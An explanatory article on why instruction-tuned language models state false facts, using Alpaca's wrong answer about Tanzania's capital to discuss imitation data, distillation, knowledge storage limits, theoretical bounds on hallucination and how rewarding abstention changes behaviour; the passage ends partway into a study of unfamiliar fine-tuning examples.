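# Hallucination in instruction-tuned language models: why they state false facts, and how training on another model's answers can make it worse

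## The wrong capital of Tanzania: instruction tuning, imitation data and hallucination

Language models are programs that write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, using probabilities learned from a very large body of writing. A fluent statement that contradicts real-world facts is commonly called a hallucination. Models of every size hallucinate. Small ones trained to follow instructions do so often, and their false answers read much like true ones.

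A standard example comes from Alpaca, a small model that Stanford University researchers released in March 2023. When asked for the capital of Tanzania, Alpaca answered Dar es Salaam, which is the country's largest city, but the capital is Dodoma. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues included the answer in *Alpaca*, their post announcing the model, as an example of its faults. They dated the change of capital to 1974, while Wikipedia's article *Dodoma* gives 1996 as the year it became official. Either way, Alpaca's answer was decades out of date.

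From here on, "hallucination" means only a false statement about the world. Some researchers also use the word for output that departs from a document in the prompt, such as a summary with a detail that the article lacks. That is a separate fault, since a summary can be false about the world because it faithfully repeats an article's mistake. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Lite* (2023), a suite of tests for language models, includes questions from Google searches in two versions. The open-book prompt includes the relevant Wikipedia passage, which a model can misread. The closed-book prompt contains only the question, as in the Tanzania example, so the model can draw only on what is stored in its parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts.

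### The Alpaca recipe

Alpaca started as LLaMA 7B, a seven-billion-parameter model and the smallest in a family that Meta had released a month earlier. LLaMA 7B is a base model, meaning that its developers trained it only to predict text. A base model may hold a good deal of information and still be awkward to use, because it continues a prompt instead of following the instructions in it. Willison (2023) explained in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* that someone who wanted a poem about pandas from such a model had to write a line introducing the poem and let the model continue.

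Instruction tuning removes that inconvenience. Developers collect instructions, pair each with a good answer, and train the base model further on the pairs. The general method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT): further training of a base model to reproduce given answers to given prompts. For a prompt *x* and an answer made of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the training adjusts the parameters so as to lower the quantity

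−[log *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) + log *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … + log *p*(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)],

where each *p* is the probability that the model assigns to the next token of the given answer. The quantity falls as the given answer becomes more probable. No term in it depends on whether the answer is true, or on whether the model had the relevant fact beforehand. Researchers who think of the answers as the actions of a demonstrator call the same procedure behaviour cloning.

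The Stanford group avoided the cost of paying people to write good answers by taking them from text-davinci-003, a model that OpenAI sold access to. They adapted a method from *Self-Instruct* (2022), for which Wang, Kordi and other researchers at the University of Washington had written 175 seed tasks, each an instruction with one worked example. Every request that the Stanford group sent to text-davinci-003 contained a list of requirements and the start of a list of twenty tasks, with three randomly chosen seeds as the first entries. The model continued the list, writing the new instructions and their answers together. The group obtained about 52,000 distinct instructions with answers for less than $500. *AlpaGasus* (2023), a later attempt to improve on Alpaca with less data, gives the exact number of training examples as 52,002. Fine-tuning LLaMA 7B on them took three hours on eight data-centre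 GPUs and cost less than $100.

The list of requirements that Willison reprinted does not require accuracy or mention abstention, that is, declining to answer when one does not know. It requires varied verbs, English, realistic inputs, and an answer of under 100 words that is "an appropriate response" to the instruction. It also requires that a language model be able to complete each task, which excludes drawing pictures and setting reminders, but not questions whose answers a smaller model may lack. The list gives a question about the world's highest peak as an example of a task that needs no extra input, so closed-book questions of fact were part of the design.

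The Stanford group also made a more basic change by training Alpaca on answers from a stronger model. Wang and colleagues had used GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, to write their data and had then fine-tuned GPT-3 itself on the result, so the model that wrote the answers had the same knowledge as the model that learned them. When a weaker model learns to reproduce a stronger model's answers, researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. The prompts and teacher's answers used to train the student are called imitation data.

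Distillation is the wider term for training a student model on a teacher model's outputs. Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs* (2026) traces the idea to 2006, when Rich Caruana's team trained a small classifier on labels that a larger one had produced. It traces the terms "teacher" and "student" to 2015 work by Geoffrey Hinton and others. A student can learn from the teacher's text alone, as Alpaca did, or from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each token, if the developers have access to those probabilities.

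### Training on other models' outputs in 2026

Training a model on another model's answers, which the Stanford group did as a cheap academic experiment, is now ordinary practice. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes model-written data as "particularly well-established" in the stages of training that follow the base model. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, corporate disclosures and government documents, and concluded that distillation in China has spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, The Straits Times, November 2026). In one of the papers, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training an Alibaba model.

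American companies do it too. In a statement published in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, Anthropic called distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" and said leading labs routinely distil their own models into smaller ones. The dispute is over using a competitor's model without permission. Elon Musk testified in April 2026 that his company xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's technology to train its models, and that AI companies generally distil one another's models, according to TechRound, which cited newspaper reports. Musk was under cross-examination about his own company and had a reason to present the practice as universal. Still, the testimony, the documents and the companies' statements all suggest that the practice is common, although none includes a figure for how many models developers train this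 way.

### A near tie with the teacher

Alpaca's five student authors compared its answers with those of its teacher, text-davinci-003, without knowing which model had written each answer. They preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. The test set, which Wang and colleagues had built for *Self-Instruct*, contains 252 instructions. The announcement does not account for the other 73 comparisons, which were presumably ties.

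The result surprised Taori and colleagues, who warned that their test might be too small and too narrow. In the same post they wrote that hallucination seemed to be "a common failure mode for Alpaca, even compared to text-davinci-003". They gave no count, so this is an impression from people who had spent time trying out the model.

The two findings are compatible. The test instructions are about things like emails, social media posts and productivity tools, and a judge can prefer one email to another without checking any facts. Alpaca had also learned its teacher's style, including its short answers. A draw on such a test is evidence that Alpaca learned to write like its teacher, but very little evidence about what it knows. Later the same year, researchers at Berkeley set out to measure this gap between style and knowledge.

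Small models still have this weakness. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a Tamil-language model with 2.5 billion parameters, names factual knowledge as the model's main limitation. The model scores at or near chance on tests of knowledge, and in one conversation it gave the Tamil word for "hundred" as the word for zero.

### Why Stanford closed the demo

The Stanford group put a public demo of Alpaca online with the announcement and took it down on 21 March 2023. Several outlets blamed hallucination. AI Business reported in the headline of *That Was Fast* that Stanford pulled the demo "for Hallucinating", and Gizmodo published *Stanford Researchers Take Down Alpaca AI Due to ‘Hallucinations’ and Rising Costs*. TechSpot's *Stanford pulls Alpaca chatbot citing "hallucinations," costs, and safety concerns* attributes that reason to Stanford itself.

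The statement that all three articles quote does not support them. In it, the group wrote that the demo had mostly served its purpose and that they were closing it because of "the hosting costs and the inadequacies of our content filters". According to the announcement, the filter used OpenAI's moderation service to catch harmful content as defined by OpenAI's usage policies. That is different from checking facts, so the second reason does not appear to refer to false answers. Gizmodo itself conceded, below its headline, that there was no word on what exactly had gone wrong.

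AI Business also reported that the team had attributed Alpaca's hallucinations to its size, but the announcement does not make that claim. It gives no explanation for the Tanzania error, and says only that Alpaca's other, unlisted limitations are probably related to both the underlying language model and the instruction-tuning data.

### What one wrong answer leaves open

The Tanzania example shows that Alpaca could get a simple fact wrong, but not where the error came from. The teacher's data may have been wrong, fine-tuning may have disrupted LLaMA 7B's correct knowledge of the capital, or LLaMA 7B may never have learned it correctly.

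The group published the training file containing the teacher's answers, and Willison set up a page where anyone can search it for a word such as "Tanzania". If an entry names Dar es Salaam as the capital, the teacher would be the most likely source of the error. If the file has the question with the answer Dodoma, then training on the correct answer was not enough to prevent the error. If the question is missing, the model did not copy the error directly from the file, but training on thousands of other answers could still have changed how it responds to this question.

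The data does contain simple factual questions and some errors. *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations* (2024) sampled Alpaca's instructions and discarded those that asked for very straightforward facts, such as the author of *Harry Potter*. *Donkii* (2023), a study of errors in instruction data, reports that volunteers have corrected mistakes in the file, partly by hand and partly by rule. It is harder to say how many mistakes there were. Wang and colleagues checked 200 examples of their own data and judged only 58% of the answers correct and acceptable, but untuned GPT-3 wrote those answers, so the figure should not be applied to text-davinci-003.

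*Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025) reports a check of 40 answers drawn at random from the synthetic data used to train its advice-giving model. A language model compared the contested claims with outside sources and judged that 11 of the 40 answers contained at least one plainly false or invented claim. No person reviewed those verdicts, and because the sample is small, the true rate could be anywhere from 16% to 43%. Even a rate near 16% would mean thousands of faulty answers in a dataset the size of Alpaca's, though there is no particular reason to think the two datasets are equally bad.

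Fine-tuning is harder to examine, because a false answer does not prove that the model lacks the correct one. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) includes a long piece of reasoning in which a model gives Athens as the capital of Greece more than once but ends on Thessaloniki. Alpaca's parameters could likewise have held Dodoma while its training made another answer more likely.

One would also have to ask LLaMA 7B the question many times, in different wordings, with prompts that suit a model which only continues text. Researchers call a fact "known" if the base model can produce it under such questioning, and "unknown" if it cannot. If LLaMA 7B could produce Dodoma but Alpaca still answered Dar es Salaam, that would suggest that the fine-tuning caused the error.

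Peinl and Wirth (2023), in *Evaluation of medium-large Language Models at zero-shot closed book generative question answering*, compared the base model with its tuned versions on the same questions and graded the answers by hand. LLaMA 7B answered 32.7% correctly, two public reproductions of Alpaca 33.6% and 46.4%, and ChatGPT 60.9%. These results tell us little about errors like the wrong capital of Tanzania, because most of the questions test reasoning and common sense, such as what happens to a glass ball that falls onto a stone floor. A model can improve at those without gaining or losing any knowledge of geography. The two Alpaca reproductions also differ by 13 points, so we can't conclude much from either one alone.

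The remaining possible source of Alpaca's false answers is its base model, LLaMA. Tatsunori Hashimoto, who helped create Alpaca, told The Stanford Daily (*How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT*, 2023) that instruction tuning "modifies the model to prefer completions that follow instructions over those that do not". On that account, tuning mostly selects among completions that LLaMA could already write. Hashimoto thought that much of Alpaca's performance came from LLaMA and that the base model was "still a key bottleneck". If so, some of Alpaca's false answers probably originated in LLaMA, before any instruction tuning.

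## Why a small model lacks or misremembers facts before any fine-tuning

A base model learns facts during pretraining, its initial training to predict text. Training on the sentence "Tanzania's capital, Dodoma, lies near the centre of the country" updates the model's parameters so that "Dodoma" becomes more probable after "Tanzania's capital". The model also uses those parameters to predict thousands of unrelated sentences, so later updates can weaken the effect of this one.

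A single update on a sentence that names Tanzania's capital mostly makes the model better at continuing that sentence. To answer "What is the capital of Tanzania?", the model has to produce the same name after different words. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) studied this with short English biographies of invented people, which gave the researchers full control over the training text. Each biography covered six attributes, such as a birth date, a university and an employer. In the researchers' earlier experiments, models that saw only one fixed biography per person could memorise it word for word but could retrieve almost none of the facts afterwards. When the biographies varied, with fifty sentence templates for each attribute and a shuffled order, models that then learned to answer questions could retrieve the facts.

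Frequent mentions of a fact therefore help by repeating the update and by showing the fact in different writers' words, which makes it easier to retrieve from a new question.

### Facts that the training text rarely mentions

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) examined how a model's accuracy on factual questions relates to its training text. ("Long-tail" knowledge means the many facts that are each mentioned only a few times.) For each question in sets such as TriviaQA, the researchers counted the pretraining documents that contained both the subject of the question and the answer. Accuracy rose with the number of such documents, in models of up to 176 billion parameters, and the study reports causal evidence as well as the correlation. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the researchers estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude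 to become competitive on questions with little support in the training text.

A document count only roughly measures how often a fact appears in the training data, because a page can mention both Tanzania and Dodoma without stating that Dodoma is the capital.

### How much a parameter can store

Researchers measure stored knowledge in bits. Choosing one birth city from a list of 200 takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. A biography in Allen-Zhu and Li's data takes 47.6 bits, not counting the name. To measure how much a model had learned per parameter, they converted the probability it gave to the correct names and values into bits and divided by the number of parameters.

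When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. With 100 appearances, the figure fell to about 1 bit. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed in seven junk tokens for every useful one, and each useful fact appeared 100 times, the model stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as it did without the junk. People who run small models on their own computers often store each parameter in 4 bits to save memory, which lowered capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 8 bits barely reduced capacity.

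Multiplied out, the rates give these totals for two common sizes of small model:

| Training condition | Bits per parameter | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 appearances, no junk | 2 | 6 billion bits (126 million biographies) | 14 billion bits (294 million) |
| The same, then compressed to 4 bits | 0.7 | 2.1 billion bits (44 million) | 4.9 billion bits (103 million) |
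| 100 appearances, no junk | 1 | 3 billion bits (63 million) | 7 billion bits (147 million) |
| 100 appearances, mostly junk | 0.05 | 150 million bits (3.2 million) | 350 million bits (7.4 million) |

These totals are extrapolations, since the main experiments used models of at most half a billion parameters. Real web text probably resembles the last row more than the first, though it mixes useful and useless material much less neatly. The loss from junk shrank quickly as the useful facts appeared more often. Adding a marker to the start of every useful passage reduced the loss from a factor of twenty to a factor of two.

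Other estimates differ because they measure different things. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random data, which contains no patterns to generalise from, and estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied a similar method to random labels and found about 0.8. Neither estimate measures the facts a model can retrieve when asked a question, so Allen-Zhu and Li's figures are more relevant here.

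It is much less clear how many bits the world's knowledge takes up. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits, but they base this on a rough guess about the content of some 20 billion words. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate by Lu and other researchers that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about 1,000 billion parameters, even with 100 passes over the data. The two collections differ, but the gap between the estimates is a good reason to distrust any claim that a 7-billion-parameter model could hold an encyclopedia.

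None of this uncertainty matters much for the example of the wrong capital of Tanzania. Storing the capital of every country would take a few thousand bits, a negligible part of even the smallest total in the table. Lack of space therefore can't be the whole reason a small model gets a capital city wrong, though it is a plausible reason for not knowing an obscure footballer's birthplace.

### A lower limit on false statements

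Even a model with unlimited storage will be asked about facts its training text never mentioned. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) derived a lower limit on how often a base model will produce falsehoods in such cases. Their proof turns the problem of generating true statements into the more familiar one of classifying statements as true or false.

Take all the plausible statements in some domain and divide them into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors. Assume that the training text contains only valid statements. Now set up a test in which half the items come from the same source as the training text and the other half are errors picked at random from *E*. Any base model can serve as a classifier in this test: label an item valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, and label it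 an error otherwise. Kalai and colleagues proved that

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

The error rate on the left is the probability that the model generates a falsehood. The term δ measures miscalibration, which is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the items above the threshold and the share of the source text those items make up.

The inequality comes from adding up the two kinds of classification mistake. If the classifier accepts a falsehood, the model gives that falsehood a probability of more than 1/|*E*|, and so will sometimes generate it. If the classifier rejects a true statement, the model has given that statement too little probability, at most 1/|*E*|. When δ is small, the model's total probability for all the rejected statements must be about as large as their share of the source text. The true ones can account for at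 most |*V*|/|*E*| of this total. The rest of that probability has to go to falsehoods.

For birthdays the term |*V*|/|*E*| is tiny, since there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. Birthdays also follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the date for a person it has never read about. The error rate then depends on how often such people come up. Suppose a training text contains ten statements about birthdays: five about Einstein, three about Marie Curie and one each about two people whom nobody else mentions. Two of the ten statements, or 20%, are about people who appear exactly once. Alan Turing devised an estimator that takes this share, the singleton rate, as the approximate chance that the next statement from the same source will be about someone new. A base model that imitates the source will give dates for these new people too, and nearly all of the dates will be wrong. The predicted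 errors are about these new people, not the people mentioned once, who are used only to estimate how many people the text has missed.

Ten statements are far too few for the formal result, which includes a penalty for small samples. With *N* training statements, and with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

where |*E*| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any one question. For 100 million birthday statements and a singleton rate of 20%, the second term takes away about half a percentage point and the third about one and a half. This leaves a minimum of 18%, less whatever δ is. With only one million statements, the third term grows to almost 12 points and the guaranteed minimum drops below 8%. Kalai and colleagues also proved that some calibrated model can keep its error rate to roughly the singleton rate, so for large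 samples their limit is close to the best possible.

The result depends on the assumptions that the training text is free of errors, that each fact is written in only one way, that the answers are random and unrelated to each other, and that users' questions come from the same distribution as the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors if the text contains falsehoods, if facts come in several wordings, or if users' questions come from a different distribution. The assumption that answers are unrelated is more restrictive, because many real facts follow patterns. For example, a model may guess a person's nationality from a surname.

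The remaining assumption is that δ is small, which pretraining tends to ensure. If a model could reduce its loss by scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down, further training would make that change. When no such scaling can reduce the loss, δ is zero.

None of these terms depends on the size of the model. A small model and a huge one trained on the same text have the same singleton rate, so this result can't explain why the small one makes more mistakes. Kalai and colleagues account for that with a separate term for models that cannot represent the truth well. Their example is the trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from the previous two. It must treat "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" identically, because both end in "out of". If "her mind" and "his mind" are the only two choices, the model must be wrong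 at least half the time, however much text it has seen. A small modern model is far better than this, but it may also lack the capacity to distinguish similar cases.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested an earlier version of the bound from Kalai and Vempala (2024). They trained very simple models, which predict each entry only from the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the singleton rate (the share of records that appeared only once) rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0 to about 50%. The bound permits this smaller increase because miscalibration also rose.

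Miao and Kearns then deliberately made a small transformer, the type of network used in today's language models, less calibrated by repeating 5% of its training examples ten times near the end of fine-tuning. It hallucinated about 40% less. The same late repetition increased hallucination in two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to LLaMA. Only early repetition reduced their hallucination, and by just 8–10%. Only the simple film models learned their facts from scratch, so the experiments support the predicted relationship but don't show how strong it is when a real language model is pretrained.

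The earlier version also uses "hallucination" in an unusual sense. *Innovation* (2026) points out that this version defines a fact as any statement the source of the training text could produce. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore be hallucinating if it stated something true that Wikipedia lacks. The 2025 paper defines errors as plausible falsehoods, which is closer to the ordinary meaning but requires assuming that the training text has no errors.

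### Why hallucination is not inevitable

The limit applies to models that imitate their training text closely, and a developer can build a model that doesn't. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never states a falsehood, but it is badly calibrated because it declines to answer far more often than the writers of the training text did. Its large δ cancels the singleton rate in the inequality, so the minimum error rate falls to zero.

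OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the paper for general readers, also rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because models can abstain when they are uncertain. Pretraining alone does little to teach this, since people seldom publish statements that they don't know a fact, such as somebody's birthday. Later training could teach models to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage abstention by giving it no credit.

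### Facts that are stored but not recalled

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often a model has stored a fact that it fails to produce. They wrote ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the name of the bassist who helped form the Scottish band Love and Money.

Two of the ten prompts test whether the model has stored the fact, which Calderon and colleagues call encoding. The model gets the original Wikipedia passage, cut off just before the answer, and either continues it or answers a question about it. The passage closely resembles the text from which the model probably learned the fact. A fact counts as encoded if, in eight attempts, more than half of the gradable answers to either prompt are correct.

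The standard for knowing a fact is stricter. Without the passage, the model must answer each of four questions correctly more than half the time. Two ask for the bassist given the band, in different wordings, and two ask for the band given the bassist. The remaining four questions are multiple-choice versions of these. Calderon and colleagues ran the whole set on 13 models, with and without "thinking", in which the model writes intermediate text before it answers.

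Google's Gemma 3 family, which they tested in four sizes, allows a comparison of small and large models on the same facts:

| Gemma 3 model | Facts encoded | Encoded and known without thinking | Share of encoded facts that are known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 14.3% | 0.9% | 6% |
| 4 billion | 42.9% | 10.4% | 24% |
| 12 billion | 63.8% | 23.6% | 37% |
| 27 billion | 76.4% | 36.2% | 47% |

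The smallest model's main problem is missing facts. It failed to complete about 85% of the facts tested, even when given the original passage. The largest commercial models mostly failed to recall facts they had encoded. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 98.1% of the facts and GPT-5 95.3%, but without thinking they recalled only 72.4% and 61.8%.

Larger Gemma models recall a steadily greater share of the facts they have encoded, as shown in the last column of the table, which I calculated from Calderon and colleagues' figures. Calderon and colleagues conclude that making a model larger increases what it stores without necessarily improving its access to it. They point out that the share of all facts that a model stores but cannot recall, even with thinking, grows from 13% in the smallest model to about 32% in the largest. But the smallest model has encoded only 14% of the facts, so its share could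 not be higher than that. Those few facts are also probably the easiest ones, which makes the improvement in recall with size more impressive.

A fact's popularity affects small and large models differently. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the obscure facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the obscure ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. In the three smaller Gemma models, obscurity had a large effect on whether facts were encoded at all. Earlier researchers attributed low accuracy on rare facts to missing knowledge. That is still mostly the cause in small models, but in large models the cause is increasingly poor recall.

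When models trained to reason before answering did so, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. Gemma 3 has no such training, so Calderon and colleagues prompted it to reason step by step. The share of facts counted as known by the 4-billion-parameter model rose from 10.5% to 14.6%, but its correct answers became less consistent from one attempt to the next.

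The encoding test is indirect because it relies on what a model writes, not on an inspection of its parameters. The result for the smallest Gemma model varies between 14% and 22%, depending on how one treats partly correct answers. The commercial models had all been trained further after pretraining. Such training can damage access to stored facts, so it may have caused some of their recall failures.

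### When a familiar answer beats the right one

A model may also have stored the right answer but give another that appears more often with the same subject in its training text. Writers mention Dar es Salaam for its port, businesses and airport, and training on these sentences makes the name more probable in text about Tanzania. The model has to learn that the word "capital" calls for Dodoma instead.

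Suppose, for illustration, that a training text mentions Dar es Salaam 900 times and Dodoma, Tanzania's capital, 100 times. Among these mentions are 100 sentences about the capital, of which 80 name Dodoma and 20 name Dar es Salaam. A prediction that fully uses the word "capital" gives Dodoma a probability of 80%, while one based only on the need for a Tanzanian city gives it 10%. If a model blends the two predictions, Dodoma is the more likely answer only when the first has a weight of more than about 57%. In a small model, or one trained on few sentences about the capital, the weight may well be lower than that.

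The evidence for this explanation is mostly indirect. Calderon and colleagues found that models did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones when they had to produce the answer themselves, but not when the questions were multiple-choice. This could happen because the model produces a strong competing answer instead of the right one, which it would still recognise. It could also happen because the reversed question doesn't prompt the model to recall the right answer, even without a particular competing answer.

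Tanzania is also an awkward test case because Dar es Salaam used to be the capital, so a model that gives it as the answer may be repeating older documents that were correct when written. Canada would make a cleaner test because Toronto is the largest city, but Ottawa has been the capital since the 1860s. One could count how often each city appears alongside the country in the pretraining text, do the same for other countries like Canada, and check whether a small base model's wrong answers tend to be the city that appears more often with the country.

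## How copying a better-informed demonstrator teaches a model to guess

A base model that has only half learned the capital of Tanzania spreads its probability over Dar es Salaam, Dodoma and a few other cities. After instruction tuning, it could avoid a false statement by answering "I don't know". But supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate its demonstrator, and a demonstrator who knows the capital names it.

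The same problem arises with robots and game-playing programs, which researchers often train to copy a teacher that has extra information, such as a map of the building. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a row of doors. One door has a reward of 1 behind it and a combination lock whose code never changes, so a student could learn the code by trial and error. The other doors are unlocked. One of them, chosen afresh each time, hides a reward of 2, and each of the rest hides a loss of 2. The teacher knows which door is the good one and opens it. A student that copies the teacher without this knowledge learns to open an unlocked door at random, and it never learns to enter the code because the teacher never does so. With four doors in all, the student loses two-thirds of a point per attempt on average, while entering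 the code would earn it 1 point every time.

A language model that doesn't know an answer can safely abstain or look it up, but a well-informed teacher has no reason to do either. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) points out that an expert who already sees the whole situation never demonstrates how to explore it, so a student can't learn exploration by copying the expert.

### Averaging over what the student does not know

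The argument has a short mathematical form. Call the question *x*, the answer *y*, and the teacher's extra information *h*. The teacher answers with probabilities P(*y* | *x*, *h*). The student has only *x*, so it must use a single set of probabilities, Q(*y* | *x*), whatever *h* happens to be. Supervised fine-tuning lowers the average of −log Q(*y* | *x*) over the teacher's answers. For a given question, that average is

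−Σ_y P(*y* | *x*) log Q(*y* | *x*), where P(*y* | *x*) = Σ_h P(*h* | *x*) P(*y* | *x*, *h*).

A sum of this form is smallest when P(*y* | *x*) and Q(*y* | *x*) are equal. The best possible imitation is therefore the second formula, which averages the teacher's answers over every possible value of the missing information, giving more weight to likelier values. Drawing an answer from this average is equivalent to picking one value at random, according to its probability, and answering as though it were known to be true.

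If the teacher asserts an answer in every case, it never says "I don't know", so that reply has a probability of zero in the average too. Weihs and colleagues proved the averaging result for imitation in general, assuming that the student can represent any behaviour that depends only on what it observes.

Applying the result to a language model takes one more step, because the capital of Tanzania stays the same and it is the questions that vary. Suppose a student model does not know the capitals of fifty countries, and all fifty capitals appear in its training data. It can memorise them one by one, but until it does, it can lower its loss only by learning what the answers have in common, which is that each confidently names a plausible city. It will then answer a question about a fifty-first country in the same way.

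The gap disappears when the teacher's extra information makes no difference to the answer. *RAIL* (2026), a study of teachers and students that observe different things, gives this as a sufficient condition for perfect imitation. Many instructions meet this condition. For example, a request to shorten a paragraph contains nearly everything needed to carry it out, so a small model can safely copy a large one's answer. The same imitation data can therefore improve a student's summaries and also teach it to guess at capital cities.

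### One question under two kinds of training

As an invented example, suppose a student model gives Dar es Salaam a 0.55 probability of being Tanzania's capital, Dodoma 0.40, and all other cities together 0.05. Its teacher always gives the correct answer, Dodoma. By the averaging formula, the student's best imitation is to name Dar es Salaam 55% of the time, Dodoma 40% and some other city 5%. It never abstains, and 60% of its answers are false. If it always gave its most probable answer, Dar es Salaam, it would be wrong every time.

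Now suppose that the student writes its own answers and receives 2 points for a right one, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. This is reinforcement learning, in which training makes high-scoring answers more probable. An answer with a probability *p* of being right scores on average

2*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 3,

which is positive only when *p* is above 0.6.

| Answer | How often the imitating student gives it | Average score, by the student's own probabilities |
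|---|---|---|
| Dar es Salaam | 55% | −0.25 |
| Dodoma | 40% | −1.00 |
| Any other city | 5% | −2.75 at best |
| "I don't know" | 0% | 0 |

Under this reward, the student does best to abstain because its confidence is low, whether or not its answer would be correct. If it gave Dar es Salaam a probability of 0.70, its expected gain from answering would be half a point, and it would give that false answer. The reward prevents errors only to the extent that the student's confidence matches its accuracy.

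Developers can choose how confident a model should be before it answers. For a confidence threshold *t*, Kalai and colleagues propose giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A threshold of 60% gives a penalty of 1.5 points, which is the rule above with every score halved, and a threshold of 90% gives a penalty of 9 points.

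The imitating student's uncertainty is still there, but it only shows when the same question is asked many times. Asked for the capital a hundred times, the student would answer Dar es Salaam about 55 times and Dodoma about 40. A user who asks once sees just one of these answers, stated with no sign of doubt.

### The case for reinforcement learning

In the spring of 2023, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied this argument to chatbots in a talk at Berkeley reported by the news site The Decoder. He described a model's stored facts as a kind of knowledge graph, or network of linked facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that reads answers off the graph. If a training question is about the genre of *Star Wars* and the graph contains the answer, the model learns to report it. If the question is about the title of the Han Solo film and the graph lacks it, training on the correct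 answer, *Solo*, teaches the model to answer without a stored fact, and so can teach it to state falsehoods even though the training answer is true.

Schulman predicted, but did not measure, that the same problem would make models hallucinate more often when another model writes their training data, as in the Alpaca recipe. The Decoder's *How ChatGPT data poisons open-source models* explains that nobody knows exactly which facts a base model like LLaMA contains, so a dataset from a much larger model may include thousands of questions that the smaller student model can't answer.

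In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Goldberg (2023) argued that the effect of supervised training depends on whether the model already knows the answer to a training question. If it does, training strengthens the link between the question and the answer, as intended. If it doesn't, the model may simply memorise that answer, which Goldberg considered harmless but not much use. Or it may generalise, as developers hope it will, but in this case it learns a general habit of making things up. He wrote that supervised training therefore "teaches the model to lie", though "lie" is a metaphor, since his argument doesn't require any intention to deceive.

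Goldberg limited the argument to closed-book questions, leaving out creative writing and tasks based on a supplied text. He thought reinforcement learning was necessary for them because invented answers are mostly wrong and so score badly in the long run.

Abstention is also hard to teach with reinforcement learning, which can only reinforce answers that the model produces. A model that has learned to answer everything may never write "I don't know". Weihs and colleagues noted the same problem in the example of the doors. A student that first copies the teacher and then learns from rewards has to find the code by accident, which is practically impossible if the code is long. Goldberg suggested starting with some supervised examples of abstention, but warned that the model might then abstain too much.

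Schulman similarly proposed that supervised examples can teach a model how to express doubt or challenge a false premise, and that reinforcement learning can teach it when to do so. But according to The Decoder, he said that the reward models OpenAI was using, which predict which of two answers a person would prefer, don't indicate how much better or more correct the preferred answer is. Human raters may also lack the information to check a claim, and so reward whatever sounds convincing.

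One reader replied to Goldberg that the evidence pointed the other way. In the OpenAI paper that Schulman co-wrote on InstructGPT, an early instruction-tuned model, supervised models hallucinated less than either base models or models trained further with human feedback. Another reader answered that the advantage over human-feedback training held only for the largest model. A more basic problem is that the figures come from tasks such as summarising, where a hallucination is a detail that isn't in the supplied text. Goldberg had excluded those tasks from his argument, so the figures don't settle the matter. The wider question is still open, and *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes the effect of human-feedback training on hallucination as debated.

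Developers can find out roughly what a model knows by questioning the base model before they tune it, and can then change the training answers to the questions it fails. Goldberg's claim that they need reinforcement learning also depends on the assumption that they don't know what the model knows.

### Changing the answers to unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama 2 7B in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They gave the base model a few worked examples, asked it each question and scored how poorly it answered. On TriviaQA, they called a question unfamiliar if more than six of twelve sampled answers were wrong. This is a looser standard than "unknown", since the model could still have answered correctly up to five times.

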